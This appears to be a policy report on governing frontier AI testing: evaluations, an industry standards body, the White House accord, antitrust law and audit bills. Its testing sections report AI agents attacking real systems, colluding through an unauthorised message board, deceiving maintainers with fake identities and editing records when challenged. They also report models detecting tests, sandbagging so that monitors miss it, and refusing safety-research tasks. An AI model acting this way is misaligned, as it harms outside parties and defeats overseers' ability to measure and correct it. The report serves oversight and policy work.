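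These results show that outside testers are useful, because each company had tests that the other did not. Fladgate reports that Elon Musk has since proposed that competing laboratories test one another's models before release. That would create the same conflict of interest as putting rivals' engineers on an inspection team, but rivals could still contribute tests to a common body without running them.

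AISI's prerelease work on Astra is closer to what a standards body would do. After real incidents earlier in the summer, AISI built a simulation in which Astra had to solve a difficult hacking challenge and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models produced all the responses from the simulated outside world, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system.

Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It wrote malicious contributions to open-source software and invented identities to deceive its maintainers. When AISI added a more explicit ban on internet access, the number fell to 2 of 500. One developer could therefore report 12% and another 0.4% for the same model, which is another reason to standardise test conditions, including the wording of the instructions. AISI found no sabotage in a separate test of whether Astra would undermine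 AI safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, had reported no confirmed sabotage in four earlier models, though two Claude models often refused to take part in the research.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In 50.6% of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be undergoing a test. At the second-highest setting the rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5.

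In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause, Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs, which puts the rate under those conditions below about 0.015%. Yet Apollo doesn't think the low rates are strong evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often recognised that it was being tested and the testing period was short. A very large sample can't fix this problem, because every run may share the same flaw.

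AISI had a similar difficulty with its simulated attacks. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake and sometimes spotted real mistakes in it. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly identified the environment as a simulation in which nobody can be hurt, the 12% figure is less alarming. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models described parts of a real environment as simulated and then went ahead, so AISI is running further experiments.

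The main remedy is to make tests look more like ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra continue each one in a simulated workspace. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A judge model that had to pick out the genuine record chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks. When OpenAI compared only the tasks where neither model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

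That comparison depends on the model writing down what it suspects, which is becoming less dependable. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this is evidence of what it could do, not of what it does unprompted. OpenAI still concludes that it probably couldn't catch such behaviour reliably.

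A standards body should therefore give more weight to seeing a dangerous ability than to seeing good behaviour. It should also keep monitoring models after release, when their inputs contain fewer signs of a test.

### Faulty and leaked questions

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was long one of the best-known measures of coding ability. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having software developers check about 1,700 problems and discarding more than two thirds of them. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the remaining problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or 16% of the full set, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

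OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. Because broken questions lower scores and leaked ones raise them, no fixed correction can recover the true scores. OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

Specialist testers make mistakes too. A router error in Zero Energy let the Astra models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect, although the models still had no login details. AISI plans to fix the error and test models from starting points both outside and inside the network.

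The usual remedy is to have a person solve every task in the intended way before any model is tested on it, and a second team examine the tasks that models fail. The protocol should also check how models succeed. In ExploitGym, a hacking test that OpenAI used for Astra, a model gets credit only if a judge confirms that it exploited the intended flaw. This keeps shortcuts from counting as skill, but testers should still record any dangerous ones.

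### Test runs that reached real systems

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

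AISI had its own incident that month, in a test where it had deliberately given agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, and edited its earlier activity when someone challenged it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of real harm. A second outside tester reported further incidents on the same day that AISI reported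 its own, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

AISI attributes part of the agents' misbehavior to its own choices. Some prompts wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, and the runs had no purpose-built monitoring. According to OpenAI, the instructions named several systems as off limits but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. Faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

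AISI is now tightening internet access, adding live monitoring that can block actions, and checking that each task can be solved within the rules. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which is safer but less realistic, since a human attacker could look things up. Copying useful websites and tools into the closed network would restore some realism.

Automatic shutdown also needs a human backup. Fladgate reports that in a September incident, a kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it. Because a standards body would regularly hold the world's most capable models with their safeguards off, it should have to pass a containment inspection itself before any developer hands over a model.

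### Secret tests and accountable decisions

Some evaluators already use secret, or held-out, tests of the kind Hassabis wants. SRE-Bench, which OpenAI used for Astra, relies on 19 privately written programs. But tests are hard to keep secret when every question passes through the developer's own servers. The body would need an enforceable promise that the developer would not keep or read this traffic. For the most sensitive tests, the body would have to run the model on its own machines.

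Secret tests also take a lot of work to replace. Zero Energy took five months to build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. To revise its tests every quarter, as Hassabis proposes, a body would need several teams building them in parallel.

The harder problem is fairness to the developer. If the body blocks a model because of a secret test, the developer can't check whether the questions were sound. After the SWE-bench audit, a complaint about faulty questions would deserve serious consideration. But if the body shows the developer the questions, it can't reuse them, and the developer could train the model to pass them without making it safer.

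The body could publish what it tests but keep the questions secret, as FINRA does with its broker exams. It could also publish the number of runs and the scoring rules. Before each review, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the questions, so that it could later prove it had not changed them to produce a particular result. Once it retired a test, it could release the questions for outsiders to examine, unless doing so would help an attacker.

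A developer that disputed a result could ask for an independent expert, with the necessary clearance and no ties to a rival, to inspect the questions and the transcripts. The expert could discard faulty questions and order a rerun with new ones. A 30-day review may not leave enough time for this, so the body should have the experts under contract before it receives the first model. It should also not block a model based on one secret test when a second, built by a different team, could confirm the result.

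## The companies' own standards body and the White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acted without waiting for the federal government to choose between an agency and a supervised industry body. A working group from the three companies began discussing a shared standards body in July 2026. In September, they and three other companies signed a White House accord on safety controls. By early December the standards body had not opened, and the signatories had only just agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. The standards body would have no federal supervisor, and the accord gives no agency the power to stop a release.

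### How the plan lost its federal supervisor

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that began with Hassabis's proposal, The Straits Times reported. On 24 September The Information described the plan for SAFA, which the companies hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

The companies originally wanted federal oversight. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order on it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026). The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed new regulation. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) attributes the stall to a lack of support inside the administration. Both explanations may be right, because Huang also advises Trump on AI, according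 to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026).

李 reports that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. Asking the industry for a first draft is reasonable, but any disagreement among the companies gives the government a reason to keep waiting.

Nearly all of these details come from The Information's anonymous sources. OpenAI has confirmed that the work exists, but not the new body's name, timetable or functions. One news aggregator later claimed that SAFA had formally launched in early October, but none of the three companies had announced a launch by early December, so SAFA was still a plan then. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI defended its programme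 of outside assessors in mid-November by saying that no standards for such work existed yet, which is hard to reconcile with an October launch.

### What SAFA would do

The companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, to be chief executive, according to ETV Bharat. They have also contacted Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden. 李 reports that the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were also under discussion for senior posts, but that the companies had not yet approached everyone on the list.

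The candidates for scientific adviser are Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Few people know more about testing frontier models, but both have conflicts of interest. METR is one of OpenAI's outside assessors, so Barnes could be advising on the rules for her own organisation's work. Christiano would advise both a private standards body and a government tester while helping to govern one of the companies they examine. SAFA could manage these conflicts by keeping each of them out of certain decisions, but it would need to publish the arrangement.

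According to 李, SAFA would support testing by third parties before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also set out what the companies must do to keep their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit outside auditors. The last two could be the most useful, because a promise to add "appropriate safeguards" above some level of danger means little until someone defines the safeguards and the level, and developers can currently hire any auditor they like.

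The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. Some members think CAISI lacks the resources for increasingly complex tests and want SAFA to run its own as well. Others could reasonably worry about duplication, since developers would have to give two testers access during the same few weeks before a release. One sensible division would leave weapons and classified hacking tests to CAISI and give SAFA the long, expensive tests of deception and sabotage, which depend more on computing power than on classified information. If SAFA only wrote standards, it would be in the position NERC was in before 2003.

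Stan notes that the reports do not describe any enforcement powers. SAFA would be structured like FINRA but lack the SEC's backing, though the founders could make up for some of that with a contract. Each member could agree in advance to publish SAFA's findings about its models and to pay a large sum if it released a model without the required test. None of the reports mentions such a contract.

Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. SAFA would write the benchmarks that decide which models need assessment, so these developers could come under its standards later, though they might not accept them. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should answer for its own products, ETV Bharat reports. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel"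 under the guise of safety. This is a sharper version of the capture objection to Hassabis's design. Gomez said he accepts guardrails but objects to who writes them.

A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry body, made a more basic complaint to The Information, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new institution, whether or not it solves the problem.

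### Three years of the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The founders and several philanthropists started a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. In 2025 the Forum published technical reports on measuring dangerous abilities, setting thresholds, building safeguards and using outside assessors. That March it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in their models.

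But the Forum has no power to discipline its members. It does not certify auditors or run a common test before each release, and its reports mostly describe good practice and the available options. Developers can follow the same report and still set different thresholds, as they continue to do. Meta is a member even though Zuckerberg now opposes coordinated standards, so a company can evidently belong to the Forum without accepting much outside influence over its releases.

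SAFA would improve on this only if its founders gave up some of the freedom they keep under the Forum. A good early sign would be SAFA publishing a standard that at least one founder's existing model failed.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei goes beyond common tests and asks developers to admit outside evaluators permanently, the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and governments to cooperate internationally. When he announced the essay, he committed Anthropic unilaterally to giving evaluators "permanent, employee-level access." Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct, and linked the essay to his own proposal for a standards body.

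OpenAI's version came out on 16 November and disappointed many safety researchers. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed really able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research said that if an employee who wasn't on an approved list contacted its assessors, the assessors would have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An engineer who wanted to raise a problem discreetly would therefore have little reason to go to them.

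OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also has a procedure for giving statements about things that assessors learn informally. Most people would still expect far more from the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Even without testing any models, a body like SAFA could help by defining the minimum access that a company must give an assessor before calling that assessor "embedded".

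Each company can admit evaluators without asking its rivals. Coordinating the pace of development requires an agreement between competitors, which may be illegal.

### Joint standards and antitrust law

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal whatever their benefits. They judge most others by a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Courts usually apply this more lenient rule to joint standards, because a common test helps customers compare products.

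| What the companies agree to do | Likely risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a test method that anyone may use | Low | Each company still decides what to release |
| Share details of jailbreaks and security flaws | Low | The information concerns safety, not prices or product plans |
| Accredit auditors | Moderate | An unfair refusal could drive an auditor out of business |
| Refuse to deal with developers that fail the test | High | It can amount to a boycott of a rival |
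| Hold all new models until an agreed date | Very high | It directly limits what customers can buy |

The government has approved of similar cooperation before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A 2004 law also lets standards organisations that notify the government limit their antitrust liability to ordinary rather than triple damages. But the organisation must be open to interested parties and balanced between them, so a body whose three founders chose its leaders and wrote its first rules might not qualify. The protection doesn't cover the companies that take part.

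Balance matters because companies have used safety standards against rivals. In the 1980s, when an association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model safety code, steel producers recruited about 230 people to join and attend its annual meeting. The proposal lost by four votes. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to exempt this campaign from antitrust law. Developers of closed models could similarly exclude open-weight models by writing a test that no downloadable model could pass and presenting it as a neutral rule. Preventing any group of competitors from holding a voting majority would make this harder.

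Agreeing to delay releases carries much more antitrust risk than agreeing on tests. Suppose three developers agree on a biology test and promise to publish the results. One fails and decides by itself to wait a month while it improves its safeguards. The other two release their models on schedule. This should be fairly safe, because the companies agreed only on a measurement. Now suppose all three fear that their models are dangerous and agree not to release before 1 March, so that none loses customers to the others. The delay may be better for the public, but it is also an agreement among competitors to withhold products from the market.

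A safety motive probably would not be a defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous and said that the argument belonged in Congress. The argument for pacing AI is similar, since it holds that competition makes developers move too fast.

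Courts and officials also have reason to distrust industries that agree to slow down. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, partly by agreeing on when to install them. The companies settled without admitting it. If the accusation was true, the carmakers cooperated to delay a safety improvement. Amodei wants companies to cooperate to delay a danger, but an outsider may find it hard to tell the difference when competitors discuss their plans in private.

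In September, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver from these rules, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded with the "moat digging" warning. OpenAI believes safety work needs no waiver. The two companies disagree less than they seem to, because they may have different kinds of work in mind. Shared tests and warnings about security flaws probably don't need a waiver, but a joint pause probably does.

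Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Justice Department can issue a letter in advance saying that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but the letter would not bind private plaintiffs. Congress could protect the companies more fully with an antitrust waiver. To meet Ferguson's objection, it could limit the waiver to pauses that a federal agency had approved in writing, for a stated danger and a fixed period, and exclude any discussion of prices or customers.

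Losing the federal supervisor made this problem worse. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas dealer, without telling him why. The Supreme Court allowed his antitrust claim, partly because the SEC had no power to review what the exchange had done. In 1975 the Court gave the same exchange immunity for fixed commissions, which the SEC actively supervised. A body under a strong federal agency could argue that the agency's oversight protected its decisions. Without that argument, SAFA would have to defend every decision to exclude a developer or ask its members to wait under ordinary antitrust law.

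### The four layers of the White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The leaders of Meta and Nvidia had opposed the earlier plan for a regulator. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord makes every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Zuckerberg, who had argued for something close to this, called the accord "a significant positive step".

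Each signatory promises four layers of control. The first is internal monitoring of a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. This monitoring covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the controls must also keep models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways". The accord sets no level of ability at which a company must add protections or stop.

An internal team must then check that the controls work and make sure any problems get fixed. The accord does not require this team to be separate from the people who build the models, nor does it give the team the power to halt a training run. If the team reported to the executive responsible for the next release, it would have good reason to describe a serious fault as a minor one.

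In the third layer, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also doesn't require the auditor to examine a model before release or to publish anything.

The phrase "as intended" also limits what the auditor checks. Suppose a company designs a filter to block 90% of dangerous biology requests, and the auditor confirms that it blocks 90%. The filter works as intended, even if the other 10% would be enough to help someone make a weapon. The auditor would need a standard from outside the company to judge whether 90% is good enough.

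Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find. The committee can help when managers ignore bad news. But its independence varies by company. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so he can replace directors who resist him.

The layers resemble the controls on American companies' financial accounts, which also combine internal checks, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Congress strengthened that system by law in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Executives must certify the accounts and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. A private non-profit body overseen by the SEC sets rules for auditors and inspects their work. The accord has similar layers but lacks these additions, so a company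 could hire a lenient auditor without breaking any rule.

The signatories promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. These meetings could give SAFA a role or compete with it, and Crowell & Moring warns that they may raise antitrust concerns. The accord doesn't exempt the signatories from antitrust law, since a president's signature on a voluntary pledge doesn't change the Sherman Act. The accord says only that turning its steps into law "may make sense" as the technology develops.

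### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Ferguson, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. Clayton has no background in the technology industry, but from 2017 to 2020 he chaired the SEC, which supervises FINRA. He told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", which suggests that he will judge any safety rule partly by whether it slows American companies.

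The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which began a 120-day period. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) gives the end date as 12 February 2027. The Force must report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role, according to *Who is Jay Clayton?* (Financial Express, 2026). It also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability".

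Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate delayed notification or inadequate corrections, but did not say what would happen to a company that ignored them.

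Michael's system would overlap with the incident rules planned for SAFA. But a government system would also reach Meta and other companies outside SAFA, and officials can pass warnings to the intelligence agencies. SAFA could still help by defining what counts as an incident, so that one company doesn't report every blocked attack while another reports only successful ones.

The Force has given no public sign that it is considering a self-regulatory organisation. It did not discuss any new laws or rules at its October meeting, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Stan. Its report on the federal role would be an obvious place to recommend one, and Clayton knows how the model works from his years at the SEC. But Ferguson would probably want firm protection for smaller competitors, and Trump's opposition to regulation makes a body with compulsory tests unlikely in the near term.

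The Justice Department started a separate Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it deals with foreign agents, criminals and fraudsters who misuse American AI. It has no announced role in setting standards for developers.

### Dates for the accord

Clayton's Force met the signatories again on 3 December and agreed on the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance by the same day, which is a weaker promise than the others.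 They and the Force also repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography pose no "immediate and widespread threat".

These dates make the accord easier to check, because an outsider can at least ask in January whether Meta or OpenAI has an auditor. But the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and perhaps before SAFA exists to accredit them. Each company will therefore choose its own auditor and probably negotiate the terms of the first audit, including what the auditor may see. SAFA's founders could reduce this problem by keeping the first contracts short and agreeing to renew them only with auditors that SAFA later accredits.

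## Bills and state laws on outside verification

The accord and the plan for SAFA both depend on companies keeping their promises. An executive order can't change that by itself because, De Mooy points out, the government can't make developers hand over their models unless an existing law gives it that power. In 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers, and California set up a system for approving auditors. A stronger bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, had not come to a vote by early December. All three focus on how a company manages its risks, and none requires an outsider to test each new model before release. The federal bills that would require such a test, including Gottheimer's, give the job to the National Security Agency.

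### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have given CAISI a statutory basis and $300 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

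CAISI's director would also have licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check developers' safety practices. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that large developers would have had to hire one. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that "large" meant having at least $500 million in annual revenue. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the IVOs would have had access to company materials and reported their audits to CAISI.

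The sponsors then split up the draft. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that in July the House Science Committee approved 11 bills containing most of the package, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The frontier safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee.

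On 19 November Trahan published an outline, but not the text, of a revised version, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revision would let stronger state laws stand. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that it would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

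Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Trahan will probably have to start again in January. Democrats will then hold the House and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. That is too few to overcome a filibuster, which takes 60 votes, or a presidential veto, which takes two thirds of both chambers. A version without Obernolte's support could pass the House and then stall in the Senate.

### What a licensed verifier would do

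The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and has two levels of outside checking.

The first applies to companies that, over three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Each year they would hire a competent outside auditor to check whether they had followed their own safety framework. The auditor would not need a licence.

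The second would apply only to companies that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over three years. These companies would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and their safeguards were good enough. Commerce could raise all these thresholds but not lower them. Ruling out lower thresholds is a mistake, because training keeps getting cheaper and a dangerous model may one day cost much less to build.

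The commerce secretary would appoint a new under secretary for AI security to issue the licences. The bill does not mention CAISI, the government's own tester, so CAISI would still lack the legal basis that the June draft offered.

An IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the IVO would have to report any material limit on its access. This is a clear improvement on OpenAI's voluntary arrangement, under which assessors can't read the company's internal messages.

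The standard itself is harder to apply. A developer passes if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to produce $100 billion in benefits, and one verifier sees a 1% chance that it will cause a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. A second verifier who puts the chance at 15% calculates an expected loss of $150 billion and fails it. Neither could prove the other wrong. The standard also lets a very profitable model carry more risk than a less useful one, which will strike many people as odd.

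Each IVO would also propose its own benchmarks and methods for the under secretary to approve. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon go out of date. But two developers could then face different tests, and readers would still be unable to compare the results. The under secretary could prevent this by including a common set of tests in the minimum requirements for assessments, which the bill allows regulations to set.

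IVOs would report at least every six months, regardless of when models are released, so a developer could launch a model the day after a favourable report and wait almost six months for the next one. Two provisions would reduce this gap. An IVO would have to file a supplementary report within a week of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, and the under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time. The developer would also have to publish its own risk assessments by the day it releases a model.

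The assessments have one advantage over a prerelease test, which is that they also cover the risks of models a company uses internally.

If an IVO delivered a critical report on 1 March, the developer would have until 15 March to describe its response. The IVO would then have a week to say whether it thought the response was adequate, and the developer would have to send that opinion to Commerce by 31 March. The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for failing to respond. It would not fine a developer that responded by rejecting the advice, although later regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

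### Emergency orders

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. Because only the secretary could order a suspension or restriction, the bill avoids most of the constitutional problems that a FINRA-style body with a veto would face.

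The FRONTIER Act sets a lower bar for "imminent" than Anthropic's October draft does. It defines the word as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. On a plain reading, only the risk has to be present, not the harm. A model that could guide a novice through building a biological weapon might therefore meet the definition even if nobody had yet asked it to do so, though a court could read "imminent" more strictly.

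Suppose the secretary served a provisional order on 1 March. The developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The order would lapse by 15 April unless the secretary replaced it with a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed. While the provisional order was in force, courts could hear only constitutional challenges.

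The export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for 19 days, so under this timetable a similar order could have ended before a judge could review the evidence. Anthropic would still have been better off than it was in June, because the secretary would normally have had to give it notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing an order. At a hearing, the secretary would also have had to disclose the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it.

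The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could not use export controls for that purpose again. It might get around the rule by giving another reason, such as keeping American technology from foreign governments. A court would then have to decide what the real reason was.

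Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. An order would also cover later models derived from the banned one. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them, so it would do little about copies of an open-weight model that other people had already downloaded.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

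Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law on transparency and safety reporting for large AI developers, after California's and New York's, and the first to require an annual independent audit. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

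The audits begin on 1 January 2028. According to Carahsoft, the developer hires a qualified auditor with no financial interest in the company and must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. DLA Piper (2026) says the auditor gets all necessary materials but must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its own framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists subjects the framework must address, such as cybersecurity and the risks of internal use, but a company could still pass by following weak measures, as with the accord's audits. The first level of checking in the FRONTIER Act has the same limitation.

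Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A public report that a company broke its safety promises would probably worry it more than the fine. A critical audit does not by itself delay a release.

### How California's SB 813 changed

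Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began in February 2025 as a plan for private regulators. California's attorney general would have designated "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms to write safety standards and certify AI models, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025). LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026) says certification would have given developers a legal presumption in their favour if sued over harm from a certified model.

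By January 2026 a state commission on AI safety had replaced this arrangement in the bill, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The version Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September no longer included the commission. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending them.

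No developer has to hire an outside verifier. If a developer hires one and is later sued, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Removing the presumption was wise, because a lenient certifier could have sold protection from lawsuits, but it also took away the main reason to volunteer for an audit. Developers may still want an audit to show to customers, insurers or a jury, but a company that expects bad results can skip it.

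Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Illinois developers could eventually find an auditor on that register or among California's designated IVOs. But California's criteria are due on the day Illinois's audit rule takes effect, so the first Illinois audits may come too early to benefit.

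| | FRONTIER Act (licensed IVOs) | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the verifier? | A Commerce under secretary | The developer, within the law's requirements | The Government Operations Agency |
| Who pays it? | Presumably the developer, under funding rules still to come | The developer | Usually the developer, at market rates |
| What may it see? | Unredacted records, staff and systems | All necessary materials, under the developer's security rules | Whatever its contract allows |
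| What follows a bad finding? | A report to Commerce and a compulsory response | A public summary and possible fines | Nothing automatic |
| Who can stop a release? | The commerce secretary, in an emergency | Nobody, on the basis of the audit alone | Nobody |

### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Under all three texts, the developer chooses its own verifier. If five developers divide their business among four verifiers, most verifiers will have only one client, and a verifier with one client may lose all its income if it writes a harsh report. Developers don't need to ask for leniency, because verifiers can see that lenient reports help them win contracts.

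SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act's annual audit rules both forbid fees that depend on the result. This ban is necessary but doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because an auditor who earns a fixed $5 million this year still wants the contract next year.

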